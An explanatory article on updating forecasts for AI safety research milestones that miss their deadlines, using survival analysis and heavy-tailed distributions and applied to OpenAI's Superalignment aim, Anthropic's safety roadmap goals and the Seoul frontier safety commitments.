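# Updating Forecasts for AI Safety Research Milestones That Slip Past Their Deadlines

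## What it means to forecast a safety milestone

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or behaviour their developers did not intend. Companies and researchers in the field often set dates for the results they hope to reach. For example, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets targets between December 2026 and July 2027 for work on security, misuse detection and policy. A milestone here is a stated safety result or action whose completion someone can judge and date. It slips when its target date passes before it is completed, or when its owner moves the date later.

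A forecast of a safety milestone gives the probability that the work will be complete by a given date, which a target date alone does not. Anthropic calls its published goals a "forcing function", a way to get many departments working on the same thing at once, and it states its confidence separately. In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has finished, changed or dropped, Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting some and had "moderate confidence" in others. Someone who has to plan around the result needs more detail, such as the probability that work that misses its deadline will be complete six months later.

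A forecast of a completion date is a probability distribution over all the dates on which the milestone might be completed, with some probability assigned to "never" where that is a real possibility. Any single date is a summary of this distribution, and forecasters of AI progress usually quote the median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines the median arrival date as the time by which a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The median has a practical advantage over the average because a small chance of an enormous delay can make the average years later but barely change the median.

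Each day the milestone remains unfinished rules out one date in the distribution, so forecasters gain evidence even when nobody announces anything.

### Survival function, hazard rate and median remaining time

The tools for handling this evidence come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes them in terms of lifespans. A milestone's "lifespan" is the total time T from a chosen starting date to completion.

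The survival function is the probability that a milestone is still unfinished after a given time t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The survival curve starts at 100% and falls. For a safety milestone, survival means that the work is still unfinished, so it isn't good news as it would be for a patient or a machine.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that completion comes now, given that the milestone is still unfinished:

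λ(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, as judged at the outset. Dividing by S(t) removes the scenarios in which the work has already finished by t. The hazard rate and the survival function determine each other, because S(t) equals e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve up to t. A high hazard rate therefore makes the survival function fall quickly.

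The median remaining time is the further time by which an unfinished milestone has an even chance of completion. For a milestone still unfinished at time s, it is the value m that satisfies

S(s + m) = ½ S(s)

Ord describes how to read the median remaining lifetime off a graph by starting on the survival curve at the present age, following the curve until its height has halved, and measuring the horizontal distance between the two points.

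Suppose a laboratory announces that it will build a new safety test. A forecaster gives a 50% probability that the test will still be unfinished after one year, 30% after two, 20% after three, 15% after four and 10% after six.

| Years elapsed | Probability still unfinished | Chance of completion in the next year, if unfinished | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 year |
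| 1 | 50% | 40% | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 2 years |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 3 years |

In the row for two years, 30 points of probability remain and 10 of them fall in the third year, so the chance of completion in that year is 10/30, or 33%. This yearly chance roughly approximates the hazard rate. The survival function reaches 15%, half of 30%, at four years, so the median remaining time is two years. The 1.5 years in the row above assumes that the survival function falls evenly between two and three years.

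This forecaster initially gave the test an 80% chance of completion by the end of year three. The same forecast implies a 60% chance after one year without completion, and 33% after two. The chance falls even though no one has reported a setback, because the early dates have passed and the forecaster has rescaled the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

While a milestone stays unfinished and no other news arrives, the chance of meeting any fixed date never rises and the expected completion date never moves earlier, whatever the distribution of completion dates. But the expected remaining time can shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on the shape of that distribution.

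### Three shapes of waiting

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, found from box-office data that film run times roughly follow a bell curve, so a film that has already run for two hours should end soon. Allen Downey's *Better Than New* analyzes a 2007 experiment in which researchers at Banaras Hindu University in India burned 50 incandescent light bulbs until all had failed. New bulbs lasted 1,414 hours on average, and those that had already burned for 1,000 hours lasted another 495 on average. Their expected total had risen to 1,495 hours, but their expected time remaining had fallen, because the filament thins as it burns and the hazard rate rises. Durations like these are thin-tailed, meaning very long ones are so rare that an overdue task should finish soon.

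Late pregnancy is different. Using records of 43,939 live births, Downey computed the average time left at the start of each week. It was 3.2 weeks at week 36 and 2.3 at week 37, so a week of waiting shortened the expected wait by almost a week. But the average was 0.68 weeks at week 39, 0.63 at week 40 and 0.59 at week 41, so waiting through those weeks barely changed the expected time left. In an exponential distribution, it doesn't change at all. The hazard rate is constant, and the survival function falls by the same fraction in every equal interval. Statisticians call this distribution memoryless. For example, a radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years has the same expected time left as a new one of the same kind.

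The longer callers have been on hold, the longer they may expect to keep waiting. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict their total time on hold after waits of between one and 23 minutes, and the answers best fitted a rule of adding about a third to the time already spent. These answers are evidence of what people expect, but researchers still disputed the true distribution of such waits. Downey's medical example uses measured survival times. Among 16,202 cases of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, average survival at diagnosis was about 14 months. Patients who lived through those 14 months survived another 18 on average, those who reached 32 months another 28, and those who reached 60 months another 35. Many patients die within a few months, so anyone still alive after a year probably belongs to a group with a better outlook.

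Durations of this last sort are heavy-tailed. Very long ones are common enough that the longer a task has gone unfinished, the more time we should expect it to still need. This is called the Lindy effect.

In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. They also warn that different fields use the term for different properties. Their definition concerns extremely long durations, whereas a forecaster with an overdue project cares about plausible delays. Distributions usually behave similarly over both ranges, but the remaining time can grow for years even if the distribution is not heavy-tailed.

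Suppose that research problems come in two equally common types that nobody can tell apart beforehand. An easy problem has a 50% chance of being solved each year, and a hard one has a 5% chance. A new problem's chance of being solved in its first year is the average, 27.5%. After three years without a solution, the problem is probably hard, because most easy ones would have been solved by then, and its chance for the coming year is about 11%. After five years it is about 7%. The change is in the observer rather than the problem, as Ord says of the general case. Ord also notes that if the hazard rate is certain to stay above some floor, here 5% a year, the estimate settles towards that floor and more waiting has little further effect.

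Shapes can also change over time. The expected time left in a pregnancy falls until week 39, as it does for light bulbs, but the wait is close to memoryless afterwards. The bulbs' average remaining life also rose for a while, between 1,700 and 2,000 hours, because one bulb lasted 2,568 hours. The expected time left on a safety project could easily fall while the plan holds and rise once the deadline has passed, since a missed deadline makes it more likely that the project was one of the hard ones.

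### Three kinds of milestone

Which shape fits depends a good deal on what stands between the milestone and its completion.

Some milestones are **research results with no known route**, such as a test that would reliably show whether an AI system more capable than its examiners is concealing its aims. No one can list the remaining steps, so forecasters have to guess the hazard rate, and years of failed attempts are among the best evidence about it. The argument from easy and hard problems applies almost directly, but only if people were trying, because a year in which nobody worked on the problem provides little evidence about its difficulty.

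Forecasters already reason this way about AI itself. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, might arrive. It revises that estimate because no one had built AGI by 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance, and the forecaster has to choose how quickly it falls.

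**Some milestones are engineering deliverables with a known route.** For example, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities, and AI analysing them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by January 1, 2027. The hazard rate for such a milestone is close to zero at first, because the system cannot work before its parts exist, and it rises as engineers finish them. Elapsed time is mainly a rough measure of this progress, and a count of finished parts is better evidence. John D. Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* models a late project whose expected finish keeps receding. It includes the caveat that the model uses only elapsed time, and that anyone who knows particular pieces are complete should use that as well. Without such detail, an overrun could mean that the team is on the last part or that it has found an obstacle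 missing from the plan.

**A promise that mainly needs a decision.** Anthropic has promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. The writing might take weeks, but completion depends on whether people with authority choose to act. The hazard rate for such a promise is likely to rise around deadlines, board meetings and periods of outside pressure, and to fall in between. Once the date has passed, further silence is evidence about priorities and willingness, but very little evidence about difficulty.

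An organization can also withdraw a milestone before completing it. In October 2026 Anthropic retired a goal on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) while it reconsidered which goals work best in that area. If withdrawal is possible, the survival function levels off above zero, and the probability of "never" grows the longer the milestone goes unmet. Suppose 5 points of probability in the table above belong to "never". If the milestone is still unmet after three years, those 5 points are part of the 20 that remain, so "never" has a 25% chance.

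Many real milestones mix the kinds, and a forecaster can misclassify them. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of automating the search for ways around its safeguards, well enough to match the hundreds of outsiders who took part in its bounty programme. It called this "a research problem" whose progress "may be hard to predict", but also said it had a technical path in mind. It finished in October, almost three months early. A forecaster who had read only the words "research problem" and assumed a heavy tail would have been too pessimistic.

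### The order of work

These ideas suggest a sequence for revising a forecast after a slip.

1. Define the milestone: what counts as completion, who judges it, and when the clock started.
2. Find comparable cases. This set of past cases, the reference class, should include censored cases, those still unfinished when someone collected the data. Leaving them out makes durations look shorter than they are.
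3. Choose a clock and a shape. The clock can be the calendar or an effort clock, which measures progress by cumulative research done. The shape is a judgement about tails, made from the reference class and the kind of milestone.
4. Update on time, by removing the dates that have passed and rescaling the rest.
5. Update on news, such as a finished component, a moved date or a loss of staff. A missed deadline is partly just elapsed time, which the previous step has already counted, so only the additional information belongs here.
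6. Compare the result with a capability timeline, a probability distribution over when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. A safety measure that arrives two years late may still be in time, and one that arrives on schedule may be too late.
7. Plan for the whole range of dates, including those on which the safety work finishes after the capability it was meant for.

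## Defining the milestone and recording what happened to it

Two forecasters who expect the same events can still give different probabilities for "solving AI alignment by 2027", because they may mean different things by it. To turn such an aim into a milestone, a forecaster has to specify what must exist or happen for the work to count as done, who will judge it, the start date and the deadline.

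The definition of "done" should establish in advance whether near misses count. Suppose a company promises automatic monitoring of its research systems and then builds a monitor that covers most of them. If nobody has decided beforehand, the company's supporters will probably say this counts and critics will say it doesn't. The grade can also depend on who judges. The goal's owner knows the most about the work but has a motive to grade it generously, while an outsider is more neutral but may see only what the owner publishes.

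A forecaster could start the clock when an organization announces a goal, when its staff begin work, or when researchers first took up the problem. The announcement is usually the best choice for judging whether an organization keeps its promises, because it is public and every promise has one. It can mislead when the goal is to solve an open research problem, because someone who starts the clock at a 2023 announcement will think the problem is young, even if other people had already failed to solve it for a decade.

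Some published aims have none of these parts. One of the five aims in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the company plans to assess its progress every year. Before putting a probability on this aim, a forecaster would have to decide which problems count, set a deadline and choose who judges whether they are solved.

### OpenAI's four-year aim

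On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a more definite goal, "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it help align more capable systems. OpenAI listed three steps for aligning that first researcher: develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process, partly by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its techniques detected them. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and gave no probability of success.

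The dates are clear enough, since the four years run from the announcement to July 5, 2027. A footnote defines "solved" partly as producing evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community". It doesn't specify who belongs to that community, how many of them must agree or how anyone would find out whether they do.

A survey could fill part of the gap. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts, are predicting what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. Their central estimate was about 41% in September 2025 and about 20% in June 2026. Fewer than 40 people had made forecasts, so the drop may not mean much. But if "convince the community" means convincing at least half of these experts, both estimates are below that threshold, even though the survey would come two years after OpenAI's deadline.

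OpenAI also pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years. In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

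One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never set a clear metric for the pledge. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. By the time the team ended, about ten months in, the first schedule would have required about 17% of a year's worth of that computing power, the second about 4%, and the third less than 1%. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received. The refused requests are good evidence that OpenAI was not treating the pledge as a priority, but if the bulk was due in the fourth year, nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

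The team lasted less than a year. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report on May 17, 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved it and would fold its work into broader research efforts. Both leaders had left that week, and Kahn put the remaining staff at about 25. Lawfare found it implausible, given who had resigned, that OpenAI closed the team because it had succeeded or because the company had concluded it would never build dangerous systems.

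When the team dissolved, some questions about its aim were settled and others stayed open. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, asked whether there would be a breakthrough before 2027 roughly as important to alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was to deep learning. Under its rules, the question would also resolve to "no" if the team dissolved first, and it resolved that way on May 17, more than two and a half years before the window closed. Its price had therefore partly reflected the chance that the team would survive, as well as the chance of a breakthrough at OpenAI.

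Metaculus has a question closer to the original wording, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. NMorrison (2023) opened it on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and it closes on June 30, 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025 and had not changed in June 2026, by which time 218 forecasters had contributed.

That figure is the chance of an announcement. A company could announce a solution that doesn't work, or find one and keep quiet. The two are linked by a simple inequality:

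Pr(announced) ≥ Pr(announced, if solved) × Pr(solved)

If OpenAI would be at least 50% likely to announce a solution it found by the deadline, then a 1% chance of an announcement implies at most a 2% chance that it finds one by then. This bound doesn't apply to other laboratories.

Changing the date and the wording changes the forecast again. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* gave a 21% chance that OpenAI would say, before 2030, that it already had the techniques to align a superintelligence. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* gave a 23% chance that OpenAI would admit, between 2028 and the end of 2030, that it didn't have them. Both markets were thinly traded, but taken at face value, they leave at least a 56% chance that OpenAI says neither, and then its own statements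 wouldn't settle whether it had met the aim.

| Version of the question | Judge | Answer or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Superalignment team still exist in July 2027? | Anyone, from news reports | No, settled in May 2024 |
| Does the team produce a major breakthrough before 2027? | The author of the Manifold question | No, settled in May 2024 |
| Does OpenAI announce a solution by June 30, 2027? | Metaculus | 1% |
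| Does OpenAI say before 2030 that it has the techniques? | The author of the Manifold question | 21% |
| Does OpenAI have a solution by mid-2027? | The research community | At most 2%, if it would announce at least half the time |

Closing the team did not formally end the four-year aim, because OpenAI had said that it expected many teams to contribute. After the resignations, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, described an approach that, by Kahn's summary, put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work for future ones. A fair record would list the team as ended in May 2024, the computing pledge as reportedly unfulfilled, and the four-year aim as open until July 2027, with strong signs that OpenAI has abandoned it.

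### Coding outcomes

A record of many milestones needs fixed categories, chosen before anyone looks at the results. These seven cover most of what happens to a goal with a deadline.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the record shows about duration |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The work is complete by the original date | The exact time taken |
| Met late | The work is complete after the original date, which the owner never changed | The exact time taken |
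| Moved | The owner sets a later date | The clock keeps running, with both dates on file |
| Redefined | The owner changes what counts as done | The clock keeps running, with both wordings on file |
| Retired | The owner announces that it has withdrawn the goal | Only a minimum |
| Abandoned | Work stops without an announcement | Only a minimum |
| Still open | Work continues, or nobody outside can tell | Only a minimum |

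"Moved" and "redefined" describe changes to a goal before its final outcome, so a goal can be both moved and met. The record should keep the original date whatever happens later. Otherwise, an owner could avoid ever missing a deadline by changing the date in time.

The same applies to rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The review is in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and it responded by extending the limit to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may well have been sensible, but applying the new limit to the old evaluations would make them look almost three months early, when they should be coded "met late".

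### Why unfinished cases have to stay in

The last three rows of the table are censored cases, which have no completion date. Dropping them for that reason can introduce a large bias.

Suppose an organization sets ten goals on the same day. Two years later it has finished five, after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. It withdrew one after 10 months, and four are still open. Among the finished goals, the median time is 9 months and the average is 9.6. A forecaster who used these figures for the next goal would be far too optimistic, because half of the goals were not finished within two years.

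The standard remedy is a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each completion, the forecaster counts the goals that were still in progress just beforehand and calculates the share that stayed unfinished. Multiplying these shares gives the survival function.

| Month | In progress just before | Finished | Probability still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
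| 6 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 | 47% |

At month 12, for example, five of the six remaining goals stayed unfinished, so the survival function fell to 70% × 5/6, or 58%. It first drops below 50% at month 18, so the median is twice the median for the finished goals alone. The hazard rate changes even more, from about 10% a month (five completions in the 48 months spent on finished goals) to about 3% (five in the 154 months spent on all ten goals).

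In the table, the withdrawn goal counts as unfinished for ten months and then leaves the calculation. This assumes that it would otherwise have finished at the same rate as the rest, which is too optimistic if its owner withdrew it because it was going badly. Treating it as a goal that never finishes raises the last figure from 47% to 50%. The difference is small with one withdrawal in ten, but it would matter a lot in a field where organizations drop a third of their goals.

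This bias is strongest in short records. If an organization began publishing goals eight months ago, every goal it has finished took less than eight months, even if its goals usually take longer.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which dates from February 2026, is such a record. It is unusually useful because the company keeps its old wordings, dates and grades. The table combines this archive with the version Anthropic (2026) updated on October 19. Anthropic groups some security projects under one goal, but the table lists them separately where their dates differed.

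| Goal | Original date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data-retention policies | April 1, 2026 | None | Met on March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Met by April 2 |
| Highly secure research environment, phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Moved on May 5 to September 30 | Moved, then met on September 30 |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a specific model | September 30, 2026 | Renamed at completion | Met on September 30 |
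| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Met on June 10, graded on July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly redefined on July 10 | Retired on October 19, partly done |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None | Still open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Still open |
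| Central monitoring of AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Still open |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | None | Still open |
| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Enlarged on October 19 | Still open |

Of the seven goals that have an outcome, Anthropic completed five on or around their original dates, completed one after moving the date, and retired one with part of the work done. The other five were not yet due in early December 2026. The three oldest of these had the same dates in the version that Anthropic (2026) published in May.

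The second part of the data-retention goal committed Anthropic, within six weeks of finishing the report, to either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not, because it had already started a large project in the area and thought its internal processes would move the work forward. The announcement met the goal as written without showing that data-retention practices had improved, so a forecaster who cared about those practices would need a different milestone.

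Anthropic originally allowed 43 days to list the components needed for the secure research environment and make a first estimate of costs and timelines, but the work took 181 days. Anthropic said it had moved resources to its broader security goal. A stated reason like this is evidence to weigh separately from the delay itself. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the milestone. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls but had done little on physical security.

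The May roadmap also gave the new date as September 15 because of a clerical error, which Anthropic corrected to September 30 in late July. Someone who had copied only the first version would have recorded a missed deadline on September 15, which was never the intended date.

The completion date for the policy goal depends on which event is counted. Anthropic promised to share a set of ambitious proposals by July 1. It counts the framework in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* as fulfilling this promise. The framework would let governments block the release of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) dates the framework's publication to June 10, three weeks before the deadline. Anthropic's archive says only that the goal was complete "by July 8th", when the company graded it. The publication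 date is the better one to use because the promise was to share proposals.

The Constitution is the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the goal attached to it was the broadest of the seven. It had several parts, and the results were mixed:

- Anthropic kept the public Constitution up to date, after changing what would trigger an update. The original promise was to publish within 90 days of an internal revision. From July it was within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the revised text.
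- It tested its models against the Constitution and included evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in all its recent model reports.
- It tried to find holes in its own arguments that the models were aligned, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely.

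Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its due date. It would be wrong to record it as "met", and "abandoned" would ignore a good deal of finished work. The best solution is to split a goal like this into parts when its owner first publishes it, so each part can have its own outcome.

The red-teaming goal comes closest to a research result. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic compared its automated system with the outsiders in its bounty programme, using eight questions from bounties it ran between April and September 2026. It tried each question against three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons, which are AI filters that block dangerous requests, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

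This is a strong result, and comparing the system with the best outsider each time made the test demanding. But the original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones. The 24 comparisons also reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less information than 24 separate tests would. Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result, and as of October had not published a full account.

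Anthropic also grades the rest of the roadmap itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", which is part of a wider change from binding thresholds to public goals. The policy does require Anthropic to discuss changed and missed goals in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess the substance of the work.

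The record has some value even though Anthropic graded itself, because the company disclosed the moved date, the weaker testing of its alignment arguments and the missing physical security, none of which outsiders could easily have found. The larger limitation is that nearly all of these goals are deliverables, such as a report, a prototype or a set of proposals, that a company can finish if it assigns enough people. They aren't open problems like the one OpenAI set itself in 2023.

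### The Seoul pledge and other dated promises

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. They all had the same deadline, which allows a comparison across the industry. The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies and what they promised. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below that level. Details of these thresholds were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

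Nine days after the opening, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. By December 2025 more companies had published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve.

The twelve include Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original signatories. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, or 63%, had therefore published a policy about ten months after the deadline. The six missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Dividing all twelve policies by the sixteen original companies would give 75%, but four more companies had joined the pledge by then, and dividing by all twenty gives 60%.

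METR counted published policies, whereas The Midas Project checked every component of the promise. A company can pass one test and fail the other, so a record should include the test used.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows a further complication. It had not fully carried out the pledge in February 2025, and METR's December list includes it. The framework that xAI (2025) publishes carries the date December 30, 2025, but this is the date of its latest update and says nothing about when a first complete version appeared. If METR's listing is enough to count as completion, the work took between about 9 and 19 months from the signing in Seoul. Statisticians call such a case interval-censored. The right way to handle it is to keep both ends of the range, because entering "December 2025" would overstate the delay and entering "February 2025" would hide it.

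Release documents are another source of dated outcomes, since developers have promised to publish safety information about their models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had published the safety document for its Deep Research product weeks after releasing the product, a clear case of "met late". Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. On April 2, 2025, a spokesperson said a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published it. A forecaster recording the case at that point would have had a censored duration and no new date to judge the company by.

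A company can also publish a safety framework and later weaken the commitments it was meant to carry out. The Seoul signatories agreed to hold back models whose risks they couldn't contain, and publishing a framework was the first step. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) covered the latest AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. All four are on METR's list of companies with published policies, so "framework published" and "commitment to pause still in force" are separate milestones with different outcomes.

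### How much the record can support

Of the cases here, only the Anthropic goals have enough detail to estimate a rate, and the first step is to decide which of them to count. Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal before its due date of January 1, 2027, so it already counts as a success. Two other goals are due the same day, but they cannot count as failures until that date passes. Counting the early success and leaving out the other two would inflate the rate. The fairer sample is the six goals whose original dates had passed by October 19, and Anthropic met four of them on time.

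A simple way to turn four out of six into a forecast is to assume at the outset that every on-time rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance that the next similar goal is on time is then

(4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 63%

The same calculation gives a 90% probability that the underlying rate is between 34% and 87%. A company with a rate in this range could miss most of its dates or rarely miss one.

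Small coding decisions also change the estimate. Treating the archive's "by April 2" and "by July 8" as completion dates would make two of the four successes slightly late and lower the estimate to 38%. Counting every goal Anthropic completed by October 19 as a success, even if late, would give five successes out of six and an estimate of 75%.

On this record, Anthropic will probably complete a deliverable that it publishes with a date a few months away, though perhaps with a later date or a narrower scope. That is a reasonable starting point for the five open goals, before considering the details of each. It is weaker for other laboratories, because Anthropic chose which goals to publish and meant them to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and no other company in this record has published a comparable archive. Performance also seems to vary a lot between companies, since some had the frameworks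 required by the Seoul pledge before the deadline and six had none ten months after it.

The record contains almost no data on how long it takes to finish overdue work. Only one goal, the secure research environment, has both a missed original date and an exact completion date. It was finished 138 days after it was first due. One delay cannot show whether the distribution of delays is thin-tailed or heavy-tailed, so a forecaster needs larger collections of projects and problems from other fields.

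## What elapsed time alone implies, under thin and heavy tails

Suppose a forecaster expected a milestone to take about four years, but after eight years it is still unfinished and there is no other news. The median remaining time could be two months or eight years, depending on what the forecaster initially believed about very long durations. Choosing those beliefs is much harder than calculating the revised forecast from them, which takes one line of algebra.

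### Updating on "still unfinished"

Removing the dates that have passed and rescaling the rest, as in the earlier examples, is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each possible duration by the chance of seeing the evidence if that duration were the true one. Here the evidence is that the milestone is unfinished at time t. This was certain to happen if the total duration is longer than t, and impossible if it is shorter. The durations that remain possible have a total probability of S(t), so the chance that the milestone stays unfinished for a further time d is

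Pr(T > t + d, given T > t) = S(t + d) / S(t)

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2000) derives the same result and points out that it stays consistent under repeated updates. A forecaster who updates at year four and again at year five reaches the same forecast as one who updates only at year five.

The formula can have very different effects on goals that looked identical at the start. For example, three goals might each have had a 90% chance of completion within twelve months. The first goal's duration follows a bell curve centred on month nine, the second's has a constant hazard rate, and the third's has a heavy tail, with a probability of 4/(4 + 3t) that the goal is still unfinished after t months.

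| Months elapsed without completion | Bell curve | Constant hazard rate | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 89% | 68% | 45% |
| 9 | 80% | 44% | 23% |

Six months without news should hardly worry someone following the first goal, because almost nobody expected it to be finished by then. For the third goal, the same six months without news halve the chance of meeting the deadline, because most of the original 90% chance came from the possibility of a quick finish.

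### Four milestones with the same median

The differences are larger once a milestone is overdue. Consider four distributions that all have a median of four years at the outset:

- **Normal**, the bell curve, with a standard deviation of one year.
- **Exponential**, with a survival function that halves every four years.
- **Lognormal**, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of durations are between 1.5 and 11 years.
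- **Pareto** with exponent 1, in which the survival function is 2/t from year two onwards and nothing finishes earlier.

| Shape | Median remaining time at year 4 | Median remaining time at year 8 | Chance of completion in the next year, at year 4 | The same, at year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.67 years | 0.16 years | 68% | 99% |
| Exponential | 4 years | 4 years | 16% | 16% |
| Lognormal | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 18% | 15% |
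| Pareto | 4 years | 8 years | 20% | 11% |

The Pareto row is the easiest to check. Its survival function is 2/8, or 25%, at year eight and falls to half that at year 16, so the median remaining time from year eight is eight years.

At year four, the Pareto milestone has a better chance of completion in the coming year than the exponential or lognormal one. A heavy tail can still allow a good chance of finishing soon, and makes the forecast pessimistic only later. The lognormal milestone's median remaining time falls from 4 years to about 3.4 after the first year, then starts to rise.

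The first few overdue years do little to distinguish the three slower distributions. At the outset, the chance that a project will still be unfinished at year six is 35% under the exponential, 34% under the lognormal and 33% under the Pareto. At year eight it is 25%, 24% and 25%. The chances differ more by year 20, at 3%, 5% and 10%. Early finishes would help to rule out the Pareto, which has none before year two. But about the same share of projects finish between years four and eight under all three, even though their forecasts for a project still unfinished at year eight differ. Under the normal distribution, the chance of reaching year eight unfinished is about 1 in 32,000, so a project that did so would be good reason to doubt both the distribution and its forecast of 0.16 years.

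### Why an unknown hazard rate produces a heavy tail

The earlier example of easy and hard research problems had two possible hazard rates. Ord extends the argument to a continuous range of rates and finds that a heavy tail appears even if the true rate never changes.

1. Fix a hazard rate k. The survival function is then e^(−kt), which is memoryless.
2. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know k and considers every value from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. The forecaster's survival function is the average of all the corresponding curves, which works out as (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).
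3. After a while e^(−Kt) is negligible, and the survival function is close to 1/(Kt). It halves whenever the elapsed time doubles, so the median remaining time is about equal to the time already spent.

The median remaining time grows as a milestone stays unfinished, because a long wait is stronger evidence against high completion rates than against low ones. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal weight on every rate from 0 to K, where K is 1 per year, the rate at which completion takes one year on average. The chance of going four years without completion is 2% at a rate of 1 per year and 67% at 0.1 per year. The forecaster's average estimate of the rate therefore falls from 0.5 per year at the start to 0.23 at year four and 0.12 at year eight, while the median remaining time rises from 1.6 years to 4.1 and then 8.

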